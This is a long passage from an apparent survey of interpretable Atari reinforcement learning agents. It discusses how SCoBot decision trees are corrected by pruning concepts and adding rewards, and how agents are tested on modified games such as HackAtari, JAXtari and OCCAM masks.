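Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.021 for time and p = 0.038 for steps). As in Pong, the maps marked the right object but left people to work out why it mattered. But the students were learning a rule of the game, whereas a reader of the Pong tree has to learn what an agent does and judge whether it is sensible. The concept explanation also came close to telling the students the solution. The researchers discarded 12 of 60 responses because those participants had not reported looking at the explanation.

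## Correcting the agent by removing concepts and adding rewards

A person who finds a bad rule in a SCoBot's decision tree, such as the Pong test on the enemy's paddle, can either remove the objects, properties, relations or actions that the rule depends on, which is called pruning, or add a reward for better behaviour. In both cases, PPO then trains a new network and VIPER copies it into a new tree. Delfosse and colleagues call the resulting agents guided SCoBots. They pruned concepts in all nine of their games and describe added rewards for Pong, Kangaroo and Skiing.

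### Four kinds of pruning

A SCoBot's information flows from objects to relations to an action, and a person can cut the flow at four points:

| What the person removes | Example in Pong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Objects or their properties | The score display, or all RGB values | No later step can use them |
| A relation function | The colour name | The software stops computing it for any object |
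| Some of the objects a function applies to | The vertical distance between the two paddles | One number disappears and the other distances stay |
| Actions | Joystick moves that duplicate others | The agent has fewer moves to try |

Deleting the distance between the two paddles is a weak correction if their heights remain, because the agent can still compute the distance from them. Removing the enemy paddle from the object list also deletes its height, and only this ensures that the agent can't use the enemy's position.

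Pruning actions requires some knowledge of the game's controls. The SCoBot paper suggests discarding FIRE, LEFT and RIGHT in Pong because they do nothing, but its table keeps all three and lists no UP or DOWN. The table is right. In the emulator's version of Pong, RIGHT moves the paddle up and LEFT moves it down, so an agent trained as the text suggests couldn't move.

### What the researchers removed in each game

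All nine guided agents kept each object's class and current position, and none of them kept colours. Here is what else they kept, and which actions they lost:

| Game | Other properties kept | Relations kept | Actions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (no enemy) | Previous position | Signed distance, velocity | 2 of 6 |
| Kangaroo | Previous position | Signed distance, velocity, 2 nearest objects | 10 of 18 |
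| Skiing | Previous position, orientation | Signed distance, velocity, centre, 2 nearest objects | None |
| Tennis | Previous position | Signed distance, speed, trajectory | 4 of 18 |
| Freeway | Previous position | Signed distance, speed, 4 nearest objects | None |
| Bowling | Previous position | Signed distance, 4 nearest objects | None |
| Asterix | Previous position | Signed distance, velocity | None |
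| Boxing | None | Signed distance | None |
| Seaquest | Previous position, orientation | None | None |

The researchers removed a whole class of object only in Pong. In the other games they mostly removed formulas. The ten actions they removed from Kangaroo are the two downward diagonals and every combination of the fire button with a direction, so the kangaroo can still punch but can't punch while moving.

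The researchers removed whatever they considered unimportant for mastering a game, and they did not test the removals one by one. The Boxing results suggest that some of these judgements were wrong. The guided agent averaged 69.0 points, compared with 97.1 for the unguided agent. It receives neither previous positions nor velocities, so it can't tell which way its opponent is moving. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but this missing information is a plausible cause.

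### Removing the enemy in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the Pong agent by deleting the enemy's paddle from the object list and training again. The new agent averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, about the same as before, and could also play NoEnemy, the version with an invisible opponent. It wins with steep shots that the enemy can't reach, which it can play without seeing the enemy.

The agent was certain to succeed in NoEnemy, because it never receives the enemy's position and so gets the same inputs there as in training. The test still confirms that the deletion worked. A game in which the enemy moves differently is a better test, because the ball may then arrive in ways the agent has not seen.

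Kohler and colleagues made a similar repair without any new training. Their readable Pong program used the enemy's height in one of its six tests, and they replaced it with the ball's height. The edited program scored about the same in ordinary Pong and kept its score in LazyEnemy, where the enemy stops moving after it returns the ball. The old threshold still worked, presumably because the two heights had been nearly equal throughout training. If the misleading cue had been on a different scale from the right one, the program would have needed a new threshold.

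### Paying the agent for a concept

The second kind of correction adds a reward to the game's own score. Delfosse and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of relational concepts:

R_expert = Σ α_g × g

Here g is the current value of a concept and α_g is a weight that a person chooses. A positive weight rewards high values of the concept and a negative one penalises them. For example, suppose g is the vertical distance in pixels between the paddle and the ball, and α_g is −0.01. The agent loses 0.4 at a step where the paddle is 40 pixels off, and 0.1 where it is 10 pixels off. The agent therefore gets feedback at every step, even if nobody scores.

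The researchers tested an extra reward for staying level with the ball in Pong, where an untrained agent rarely wins a point. The ball can arrive anywhere in a range of 156 pixels. To send back a steep shot, the agent must hit it with the outer 3 pixels at either end of the paddle, and the enemy still returns about 22% of these shots. The researchers therefore estimated the chance of winning a point at 6/156 × 0.78, or about 3% per ball. At roughly 60 steps per attempt, winning a point should take about 33 attempts, or 2,000 steps. In their experiment, a random agent needed 2,230 steps on average. With the extra reward, a beginning agent won a point about every 820 steps.

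This result measures how soon an agent first sees a success, not how well it plays after training. The extra reward also encourages something slightly different from winning, because a paddle centred on the ball returns it flat and the enemy catches flat shots. The agent still has to learn steep shots from the game's own score.

Delfosse and colleagues add that agents trained with this reward did not rely on the enemy, but they give no figures. The reward alone does little to prevent the shortcut, because an agent that followed the enemy's paddle would also collect most of the extra reward, so deleting the enemy is safer.

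The paper's Pong formula and both of its Skiing formulas omit the minus sign that its text implies. As printed, they would reward an agent for staying away from the ball or the flags, so anyone reusing them should check the signs.

### Kangaroo: rescuing the joey

The goal of Kangaroo, according to its documentation, is for the mother to reach the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey. But the game also awards points for punching monkeys, and Delfosse and colleagues state that punching earns more in total than climbing. Their unguided agents stayed on the bottom floor and punched. The agents were pursuing the score they had been given, but that score poorly described what people wanted, so the problem differs from the shortcut in Pong.

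The main text describes the added reward as based on the distance between the mother kangaroo and the joey, but the code in the appendix bases it on the mother's platform and movement and does not use the joey's position. On the lowest platform, the code gives a reward of 1 for each pixel she moves right. On the next, it rewards moving left, and the direction keeps alternating on higher platforms. Wherever she is, it adds 0.2 for each pixel she climbs.

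In the Kangaroo frame described earlier, the mother is at x = 65 on the lowest floor and the ladder is at x = 132. The code therefore rewards her for walking toward the ladder. Walking away from it subtracts as much reward as walking toward it adds, so she can't build up reward by pacing back and forth.

With this reward, the guided agents completed the level every time, while pixel agents and unguided SCoBots did not complete it. The guided agents also scored more points than the unguided ones (4,050 against 2,777), so at this level of skill, the rescue earned more than punching. But the reward is close to a set of directions, because a person worked out the route and wrote it into the code. If somebody moved the ladders, the same code would reward walking the wrong way.

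### Skiing: a reward that made the agent stop

Skiing has a different problem, known as credit assignment. The agent loses between 3 and 7 points at every step, depending on the time that has passed. The game scores the gates only at the end of the run, in one large sum based on how many the skier passed, so the agent cannot easily tell which of its many earlier moves led to that sum. Both the pixel agents and the unguided SCoBots averaged −23,004 points, worse than random play (−17,098).

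The researchers first added a reward for being horizontally close to the two flags of the next gate. The agent learned to ski between the flags and stop there. The reward is the same everywhere between the flags and lower outside them, so it gives a skier between them no reason to move on. For example, if the flags are at x = 60 and x = 92, the distances to them add up to 32 for a skier at 70 (10 + 22) or 80 (20 + 12), but to 52 for a skier at 50 (10 + 42).

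They then added a second reward for the skier's downhill speed. The formula in the main text also replaces the distance to the flags with the change in that distance since the last step, so a skier who stands still earns nothing from it. With these rewards, the guided agents averaged −6,530 points, close to the human reference of −4,336, although scores varied widely between runs.

The first attempt failed even though the reward was a simple sum of two named concepts. People could read the formula, but they learned what the agent would do with it only by watching it ski.

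### Rewards that do not need a bottleneck

Of the three repairs, only the one for Pong used pruning alone. The guided agents in Kangaroo and Skiing had both pruned concepts and an added reward, and the researchers did not test the two changes separately. The added reward probably accounts for most of the correction, because pruning doesn't make a rescue worth more points or show which gate earned points.

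An added reward doesn't require an interpretable agent. Separate code computes the reward from object positions during training, and any kind of agent can receive it. A pixel agent could have learned from the same Kangaroo reward. The published comparison gave that reward only to SCoBots, so it can't show whether they learn more from it than pixel agents would.

In *OCALM*, Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues (2024) trained pixel agents on object-based rewards written by a language model. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a short description of the game and OCAtari's definitions of its objects, without the score display. The model first wrote functions for useful relations, such as whether a chicken and a car have collided, then used them in a Python reward function, and finally rescaled the rewards to lie between −1 and 1. For Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, the program gives 1 for reaching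 the top, a small reward for progress, and −1 for hitting a car.

PPO then trained the pixel agents on this reward alone, and the researchers used the real game score only to test them. They also tried a version in which the language model wrote the reward directly, without the steps for relations and rescaling. The average game scores were:

| Game | Trained on the game score | Trained on the written reward | Written without the relations step | Random play |
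|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.8 | 32.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 16.4 | −15.8 | −20.7 |
| Seaquest | 1,132 | 672 | 243 | 68 |
| Skiing | −23,921 | −28,578 | −30,000 | −17,098 |

In Freeway and Pong, the agents played almost as well as agents trained on the real score. In Seaquest they scored little more than half as much, and in Skiing they failed completely. The language model wrote each reward in one attempt, without feedback from training, whereas Delfosse and colleagues revised their Skiing reward after seeing the agent stop between the flags.

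The written rewards are readable even though the agents are not. Researchers could therefore trace the failure in Freeway to a bug in the reward's code, which did not identify the chicken the agent controls. But a readable reward describes only what the agent was trained to do. The pixel agent that learned Pong from such a reward may still locate the ball by looking at the enemy's paddle.

A remark in the SCoBot paper suggests that its rewards for Kangaroo and Skiing also came from a language model, although elsewhere the paper calls them simulated feedback from human experts. Either way, a person still had to notice that the agent was pursuing the wrong goal.

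### Knowing what to remove

The Pong repair is a one-line change, but someone first had to discover the shortcut, and pruning does not help with that. Dillies and colleagues write that methods for finding and correcting such correlations automatically are still underexplored.

An agent's score is a poor guide to whether a person has removed the right concept. If the person had removed the ball concept instead of the enemy concept, the agent might still have played ordinary Pong fairly well, and the mistake would have shown up only in a modified version of the game.

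A concept can also be both misleading and useful. A strong Pong player looks at the opponent to decide where to aim. Removing the enemy concept stops the agent from using the enemy to find the ball, but also from aiming away from it. This did not affect the score against Atari's simple opponent, but it could against a better one. Ideally, the agent would use the enemy's position only for aiming, but none of the four kinds of pruning allows this because each removes a concept for every purpose.

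Pruning a concept stops the agent from using that cue, but the agent can still rely on other misleading ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested several object-centric agents, including SCoBots, on modified games. They handled changes to a game's appearance better than pixel agents did, but many still relied on shortcuts when the game's behavior changed.

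### Correcting a pixel agent through its attention

People can also try to correct a pixel agent by telling it where to look. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to do this on four Atari games, including Pong, and a simple taxi game. With both methods, a trainer watches the agent play, marks its moves as good or bad and draws boxes around the objects that matter. The main experiments used a program instead of a human trainer.

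The first method adds a penalty during training whenever the agent's saliency map differs from the trainer's boxes. This is the most direct way to turn a saliency map into a correction. Similar penalties had worked for image classifiers, but here the agents failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games. Guan and colleagues suggest that matching the boxes conflicted with earning reward, and that reinforcement learning is too unstable to handle both goals.

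The second method, EXPAND, blurs everything outside the boxes and trains the network to value each move the same with and without the blur. Its agents learned faster than those that only received good or bad marks, except in Montezuma's Revenge, where the two groups did about equally well. In Pong, its agents needed about 35% less experience to reach near-perfect play.

But EXPAND would not have fixed the Pong shortcut, because the simulated trainer marked the ball and both paddles as relevant. A trainer who knew about the shortcut could have left the enemy's paddle outside the boxes, so that the blur covered it. This would be a rough equivalent of pruning for pixel agents, and it would also depend on a human noticing the shortcut. It would be less strict than pruning, because the network would still receive the enemy's pixels and training would only discourage it from using them.

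A more recent method gets its boxes from human gaze. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while they played 15 Atari games for a total of 1,160 minutes. They then trained networks to copy the players' moves (imitation learning), with an extra training term that pushes the network's strongest activity toward the places where the player looked. Unlike the penalty that Guan and colleagues tried, this term worked, perhaps because copying recorded moves is more stable than learning from reward.

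Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested for shortcuts using versions of the games that show the previous move on the screen. Because players often make the same move several times in a row, an agent trained to copy them can learn to repeat the displayed move instead of responding to the game. The gaze term improved scores by 13.0% on average in the normal games and by 27.1% in the versions that show the previous move.

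The misleading display still lowered the agents' scores considerably. In Demon Attack, it cut the plain copying agent's score by 64% and the score of the agent with the gaze term by 61%. The gaze term helped more in Q*bert, where it reduced the drop from 58% to 37%. The method also assumes that players look only at what matters, which its developers acknowledge is not always true. A Pong player who glances at the enemy's paddle would train the network to attend to it too.

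Another option is to remove pixels before the network sees them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) introduces OCCAM, which blanks out every pixel that doesn't belong to an object. This eliminates background cues but leaves the enemy's paddle visible. Blanking out the paddle as well would make the correction as strict as in a SCoBot, because the network would have no other source for the enemy's position. Pruning is therefore possible without a concept bottleneck, provided one knows where the objects are and which of them to remove. A readable tree is a good way to find out which to remove.

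### Accepting an edit only if nothing else gets worse

A correction can also damage something that worked before, as may have happened in Boxing. *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), whose team overlaps with the one behind SCoBots, builds a check for this into the correction process. The agent's policy is a set of readable rules and definitions that an ordinary program executes. After a round of attempts at a task, a language model reads the records, guesses which rule is at fault and proposes a specific edit. Other software then decides whether to accept it.

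The software first checks that the edit is well formed. It then compares the old policy K with the edited policy K′ on two sets of tests. The focused tests cover the behaviour that the edit should improve, and the protected tests cover behaviour that must not suffer. It accepts the edit if

protected(K′) ≥ protected(K)

and, in addition, one of these is true:

- focused(K′) > focused(K)
- focused(K′) = focused(K), and a measure chosen in advance, such as the number of invalid actions, has improved

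Otherwise the old policy stays in place, and the software records the failed proposal.

In the paper's example, an agent repeatedly tries to put an object into a closed cabinet. The edit adds a rule to open the cabinet first. The software accepts the edit only if the agent now succeeds with closed cabinets and still does as well as before with open cabinets, with places that don't open, and at fetching objects.

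Cao and colleagues started with an empty set of rules on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Three rounds of edits added 13 rules and raised the success rate from 0 to 100%. The first round fixed all 41 tasks that involve picking up and placing objects, the second fixed all 18 that involve using a lamp, and the third fixed all 75 that involve cleaning, heating or cooling something. No round reduced success on tasks the agent could already do.

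The result is less impressive than it looks. The edits mostly added rules for kinds of task at which the agent had always failed, and such rules are less likely to interfere with others than changes to a rule already in use. The three groups also add up to 134 tasks, the size of the final test, so the system was apparently repaired on the same tasks used to measure its success. The protected tests also cover only behaviour that somebody thought to include.

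Cao and colleagues tested Kintsugi on text-based tasks and simulated robot manipulation, not on Atari. The check would be useful for SCoBots, perhaps more than for Kintsugi's own rules, because an edit in Kintsugi changes one entry, while pruning a SCoBot produces a newly trained network and a new tree in which any rule may be different. If the protected test had been the ordinary score, the Pong repair would have passed at 17.5 against 17.2, and the pruned Boxing agent would have failed.

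## Testing agents on changed versions of the games

Reading a pruned SCoBot's new tree is a sensible check, but it can miss faults. Suppose a Kangaroo tree moves the mother up if her x is greater than 130. Someone who knows the game will approve, because the ladder on the lowest floor is at x = 132. But the rule works only as long as the ladder stays there, and the tree does not show this dependence.

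The other way to check an agent is to change the game and let the agent play without further training, as in Pong's NoEnemy and LazyEnemy tests. Such tests also work on pixel agents, so we can use them to compare the two kinds of agent directly.

### Overwriting the console's memory

The original games are closed programs, so researchers can't simply edit their rules. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) instead changes the games' memory while they run. It uses OCAtari's knowledge of which bytes control which objects, but writes new values into those bytes rather than reading them. In Freeway, writing 0 into bytes 77 to 86, which hold the cars' colours, turns every car black. Writing the same number into each of bytes 33 to 43, which control how the cars move, makes them drive at the same speed, in line with each other.

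The method depends on finding the right byte. In Pong, bytes 21 and 50 both hold the position of the enemy's paddle, but only writing to byte 21 changes what the enemy does. Byte 50 is a copy, which the game overwrites at the next step.

LazyEnemy, the version of Pong in which the enemy stops after returning the ball, takes more than one overwrite. At each step, the program compares the ball's current and previous positions to find its direction. If the ball is travelling toward the agent, the program puts the enemy back at the height where it hit the ball. If the ball is travelling toward the enemy, the program lets the game move the enemy as usual.

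The 2024 release of HackAtari had 50 variations of 16 games. Some change only colours, while others alter how objects behave, swap the maze, remove threats or replace the reward. HackAtari can change only what the game keeps in memory, so it can remove the monkeys from Kangaroo but can't move the ladders.

A low score on a variation would mean little if PPO could not learn to play it at all. Delfosse and colleagues therefore also trained new pixel agents on the variations themselves. The average scores were:

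| Variation | Ordinary agent, ordinary game | Ordinary agent, variation | Agent trained on the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, LazyEnemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing, only one arm can punch | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pacman, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Freeway, all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |

In the first four rows, the agents trained on the variation did about as well as ordinary agents did on the ordinary game. PPO can learn these variations, so the ordinary agents failed because of what they had learned before. In Kangaroo, even the agents trained without monkeys scored 0. Removing the monkeys makes the game easier for a person but harder for PPO to learn, because an agent with no monkeys to punch has to find the rewards further up the screen, and the agents never reached them by trial and error.

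### Performance change

A variation can change how many points are available in a game. The usual measure is therefore performance change, which counts only points above random play and scores random play separately in each version:

performance change = ( (S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org) ) / |S_org − R_org|

S is the agent's score, R is the score of random play, and the subscripts stand for the modified and the original game. A value of 0 means the agent kept its full advantage over random play, and −100% means it lost all of it. A positive value means its advantage was larger on the modified game.

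For example, a pixel agent trained with PPO scored 18 in ordinary Pong and −15 in the LazyEnemy variation. If random play scores −20.7 in both, the agent beat it by 38.7 points in the ordinary game and 5.7 in the variation. The performance change is then (5.7 − 38.7) / 38.7, or about −85%.

The separate random scores matter in a game such as Asterix. In a version where Obelix replaces Asterix, the raw score of a pixel agent trained with DQN dropped 63%, from 10,212 points to 3,812. Random play scores about 219 in the ordinary game and 2,063 in the Obelix version, so the agent's margin over random play fell by 82%.

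The formula fails when an agent was no better than random in the original game. In Bowling, a SCoBot scored 51 and random play scored 63. In a variation of the game, the SCoBot scored 0 and random play scored 90. The formula gives a performance change of about −650%, mostly because the denominator is tiny.

### People and pixel agents on the same changes

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* applied this measure on a larger scale, to 17 games and more than 30 variations. Most of the variations make a game easier or change only its appearance. The researchers tested pixel agents trained with six methods, including PPO, DQN and IMPALA, a method that collects experience from many copies of a game at once. Each agent played 30 episodes per setting, without further training. The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results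 so that a few extreme episodes don't affect them.

To check that the variations really were easy, the researchers also recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Different passages of the paper put the number of participants at 128, 134 and 160. Each person played one of 15 games. They practised the ordinary version for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played one variation for 15 minutes, with a bonus payment for high scores. These are some of the results, with the score in the ordinary game first and the score in the variation second:

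| Game and change | People | Pixel agent, PPO | Pixel agent, IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player is red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Freeway, cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, ice floes moved to easier positions | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pacman, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
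| Pong, LazyEnemy | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |

People's average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and by about a third in Ms. Pacman, where the maze was unfamiliar. The pixel agents' scores mostly fell sharply. In Boxing, changing the colour of the player's figure lowered the scores of all six kinds of agent from between 77 and 99 points to 0 or below. In Freeway, most of them could no longer cross the road when nothing on it was moving.

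The human averages are imprecise. Only about ten people played each game, and the 95% confidence intervals for the ordinary game and the variation are clearly separate in just six games (Asterix, Bowling, Freeway, Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest). Everyone played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, so some of the improvement probably came from that. People could also learn during the test, while the agents' networks were fixed. But a little more practice can't explain the fivefold increase in Kangaroo, and the ability to adjust during play is part of what the researchers wanted to compare.

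The comparison is better evidence of how well players adapt to change than of how well they play. The people were beginners and lost badly at Pong even against the lazy enemy, with an average of −12, close to the PPO agent's −15. The agent's performance change is −85% and theirs is about +55%, mainly because the agent started from a much higher score.

The zeros in the table also have different causes. An agent that can't play Boxing with a red figure has learned the right skill but tied it to a colour. In Seaquest, agents score nothing without enemies because they learned to shoot and never learned to rescue divers. The game's reward led to this, as it did to the punching in Kangaroo, so it is not a shortcut like the one in Pong. The human players knew that divers were worth saving, or worked it out.

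### A pixel agent that kept its score

Not all pixel agents learn to follow the enemy in Pong. The IMPALA agent scored 9 points in the ordinary game and 6 with LazyEnemy, a performance change of only about −10%. It played the ordinary game much worse than every other agent except the one trained with C51, a variant of DQN. But weakness doesn't explain why IMPALA's agent held up, because C51's agent scored 5 in the ordinary game and fell to −13 with LazyEnemy. IMPALA's training may have settled on a rule that relies on the ball.

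IMPALA's agents were not robust in general, as the rest of the table shows. Freeway shows how arbitrary the failures can be. In one version all cars stand still, and in another they stand still at the edge of the screen. IMPALA's agent scored 35 in the first version and 11 in the second, while PPO's scored 8 in the first and 39 in the second. A person would hardly notice the difference. A single variation is therefore weak evidence about an agent, whether the agent passes or fails.

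### Agents that receive objects

The same study tested whether agents do better when their input consists of objects. These agents all trained with PPO and differed mainly in what they received. One kind used a neural network that read the object list directly, and SCoBots used relations computed from the list. The other four kinds received simplified pictures from OCCAM, the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* that blanks out everything except the objects:

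- Object masks keep each object as the game draws it.
- Binary masks replace each object with a plain white rectangle.
- Class masks give each rectangle a shade that stands for the object's class.
- Planes use a separate black-and-white picture for each class, so that all enemies appear in one picture and all missiles in another.

The table gives each agent's score in the ordinary game and then in the variation:

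| Input | Boxing, player is red | River Raid, new colours | Frostbite, floes moved | Pong, LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 99 → −1 | 16,186 → 368 | 301 → 9 | 18 → −15 |
| Object masks | 94 → 80 | 7,948 → 7,638 | 278 → 11 | 18 → 12 |
| Binary masks | 96 → 96 | 7,958 → 7,850 | 290 → 4 | 19 → 12 |
| Class masks | 94 → 95 | 7,803 → 7,867 | 265 → 1 | 19 → 3 |
| Planes | 97 → 96 | 7,990 → 8,042 | 278 → 28 | 19 → 17 |
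| Object list | 87 → 87 | 2,175 → 2,175 | 2,821 → 60 | 19 → −20 |
| SCoBot | 51 → 51 | 2,230 → 2,230 | 1,931 → 70 | 16 → 17 |

Colour changes hardly affected the agents that received objects. This is almost guaranteed for the object list and the SCoBots, because RAM extraction does not depend on colour. Object masks protect less well because they keep the original colours. When the paddle and ball in Breakout turned red, the agent with object masks fell from 216 to 99 points. The agent with binary masks stayed at about 256.

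The agents did poorly when the gameplay changed. In Frostbite, moving the ice floes to easier positions left every agent with almost no points, and in Seaquest without enemies every agent scored 0. The network that read the object list did worse than the pixel agent with LazyEnemy, evidently because it had learned to follow the enemy. The paper concludes that object-centric input alone does not solve the problem.

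According to the study, SCoBots' performance dropped by 20% overall, the least of any agent. It fell by less than 30% in nine of the 15 games that the people had played. In Freeway with stationary cars, the SCoBot improved from 30 to 41, while the network with the object list dropped from 31 to 0. But SCoBots lost nearly all of their performance in Frostbite, Ms. Pacman and Seaquest, and about 85% in Bank Heist with two police cars.

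### How much the SCoBot result proves

The 20% figure for the SCoBots' drop seems to mean 20 points on the human-normalised scale, where the human reference is 1, not a fifth of the SCoBots' own score. The poster for *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* shows the drop as −0.2 on that scale, compared with −1.2 for the pixel agent trained with PPO. An agent that scores little to begin with can't lose much on such a scale.

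Relative drops have a similar bias. In Amidar, the SCoBot scored 116 both before and after the player's figure changed into a paint roller. The pixel agent fell from 1,052 to 271, a loss of about 74%, but still scored more than twice as high as the SCoBot. When compared only by their scores on the 15 variations, the two agents are closer than their drops suggest. The SCoBot scored higher in seven games, the pixel agent in six, and both scored 0 in Kangaroo and Seaquest.

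The nine games in which SCoBots lost less than 30% are also a mixed group. By the published scores, they are Amidar, Asterix, Boxing, Breakout, Freeway, Pong, River Raid, Space Invaders and StarGunner. In Amidar, Boxing and Breakout, only the appearance of objects changed, and a SCoBot that reads the game's memory can't detect that. Games where the behaviour or position of objects changed, such as Freeway, Pong and Space Invaders, provide better evidence.

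The comparison also doesn't fully control for training. The agents came from several projects, the researchers trained some themselves, and some had trained for longer than others. An agent that trains longer on one fixed game has more time to adapt to its peculiarities, so part of the difference between a pixel agent and a SCoBot could be due to training rather than input.

It is also unclear whether the SCoBots were guided, because the tables label them only as "ScoBots". In Pong, unguided agents in the SCoBot paper fell to the level of random play when the enemy was hidden, and in the 2025 study the network that read the full object list fell to −20 with LazyEnemy. The SCoBot scored 17 under the same conditions, so somebody had probably removed the enemy's paddle from its concepts. If so, the result confirms that the human repair worked, but it doesn't show that a SCoBot resists shortcuts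 without one.

In the ordinary version of Kangaroo, however, the SCoBots in the 2025 study scored 0, whereas the published SCoBots scored thousands of points with or without guidance. These were evidently not the same agents. Eight of the 15 games, including Frostbite and Ms. Pacman, don't appear in the SCoBot paper, so their agents must come from other training runs. A fair test would report which concepts each agent received and use variations that the person doing the pruning had not seen.

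### Robustness from masked pictures

OCCAM raises a different challenge to SCoBots, because it reduced the Pong shortcut without naming a single relation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* reports agents that all scored a perfect 21 in ordinary Pong. With LazyEnemy, they scored as follows:

| Input | Score with LazyEnemy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | −4.4 | −11 to 0 |
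| Object masks | 20.0 | 20 to 20 |
| Binary masks | 11.3 | −2 to 20 |
| Class masks | 8.3 | 3 to 14 |
| Planes | 12.4 | −1 to 20 |
| Object list | −21.0 | −21 to −21 |

The mask agents also kept a score of 21 when the enemy was invisible. The researchers take this as evidence against the SCoBot paper's claim that fixing the Pong problem requires turning the picture into symbols.

They attribute this to the way a convolutional network examines small neighbourhoods of the picture. The ball is next to the paddle when it bounces, while the enemy is on the other side of the screen, so the network learns to use the ball more easily. In an object list, the ball's height and the enemy's height are two numbers, so the ball's nearness to the paddle doesn't make its height easier to use.

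This explains why pictures might be better than lists, but not why masked pictures are better than ordinary ones. The pixel agent has the same kind of convolutional network and still lost to the lazy enemy. Pong's background is already nearly blank, so the mask removes very little. The wide intervals for binary masks and planes suggest that agents learned to follow the ball in some training runs but not in others. With only three training runs per input, chance may account for part of the differences between the masks. The 2025 study found the same broad pattern, but object masks scored 12 instead of 20. It reused some agents from the OCCAM project, so it is not a fully independent confirmation.

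Masks can also remove information that the agent needs. In River Raid, the player flies a plane along a river, and OCCAM blanks out the river because it isn't an object. In the ordinary game, agents with masks still scored about as well as the pixel agent. In a variation called Linear River, which changes the river's course, the pixel agent's score fell from 7,849 to 6,689, while the mask agents' scores fell from about 8,000 to between 2,700 and 2,930. The mask agents had presumably memorised where the banks were, just as an agent that works from OCAtari's lists has to memorise the walls of a maze.

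Across games, the masks protected agents well against new colours but not against changes in game behaviour. Freeway agents, for example, still lost a large part of their score when the cars moved differently.

The project has since concentrated on planes, under the name "object channels". In *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, the journal version of the work, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) report that these channels make agents substantially more robust while keeping their scores in the ordinary games competitive. They also found that agents given both the channels and the raw pixels are more robust and need less training than agents given pixels alone. Including the pixels should keep the riverbanks visible, but it also restores every misleading cue in the picture, so any gain in robustness depends on the network relying more on the object channels.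 Object channels are easier to apply than a SCoBot because they work with standard networks, but a person still can't read what the agent does with them.

### Editing the rules instead of the memory

JAXtari, the collection of Atari games rewritten in JAX, removes HackAtari's main limitation because its users can edit the games' rules directly. Some modifications change the program before the game starts, for example the strength of gravity, the speed of enemies or how monkeys appear. Others change the game's state after each step, for example by moving or hiding an object. Users can also combine changes. In Kangaroo, they can replace the falling coconuts with slightly larger fireballs to test whether an agent that dodges coconuts also dodges other dangers.

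Delfosse and colleagues used these modifications to test PPO agents trained on 15 unmodified JAXtari games. Agents from three training runs per game each played 10 episodes in every variation, which took two hours in total on a graphics processor. Performance fell in most cases, including on simplified games, and rarely improved. In several games, changing only the pictures of the objects, not the rules, made pixel agents fail. The work extends the findings from HackAtari to a wider range of changes and to a separate implementation of the games, although much of the same group built both.

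The paper also reports the average absolute change in performance, and treats the fact that it stays well above zero as evidence of consistent collapse. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even an agent unaffected by a variation will score slightly higher or lower from one set of episodes to the next, and these differences can't cancel out when their signs are removed. The signed changes are better evidence.

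A more basic problem is deciding which changes are fair. JAXtari includes versions of Asteroids and Beam Rider that punish the player for shooting. An agent trained to shoot will do badly in them, but only because it does what its training rewarded. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some modifications change the goal or the best strategy, and label every modification by its type and expected effect. They recommend reporting changes in appearance, behaviour, reward and difficulty separately, because a single average would mix failures caused by shortcuts with failures on tasks the agent never had a chance to learn.

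Because the variations run as fast as the ordinary games, researchers can also train agents on them. An agent that meets ladders in many positions during training can't succeed by memorising one position. Delfosse and colleagues propose this training to prevent shortcuts but did not test it. An agent trained this way can still come to depend on anything that stays the same in every training version.

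## Replacing perfect object data with learned perception

Most results so far depend on object lists that OCAtari reads from the console's memory with few errors. An agent that sees only the screen needs a detector, and a learned detector misses, misplaces and mixes up objects. These errors carry over into the relations and the decision tree. Training can also cause a subtler problem by changing what a number measures while its name stays the same.

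### Finding objects without labels

*SPACE* (Lin, Wu et al., 2020) presented a neural network that separates the objects in an image from the background without labelled examples. It learns by compressing each image into a short code and redrawing the image from that code. One part of the code describes the background. The other part divides the image into a grid and stores separate numbers for each cell, giving whether an object is there, its position and size, and its appearance. After training, a program can skip the redrawing and read the objects from the code. On seven Atari games, SPACE reached an average F1 of only 31%.

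Training a network to reconstruct the screen works badly for tiny objects. A projectile in Kangaroo covers 6 of the screen's 33,600 pixels, and about 3 after the usual resizing to 128 by 128. A network that leaves it out still gets more than 99.9% of the pixels right, so training hardly penalises the omission, even though the projectile can end the game.

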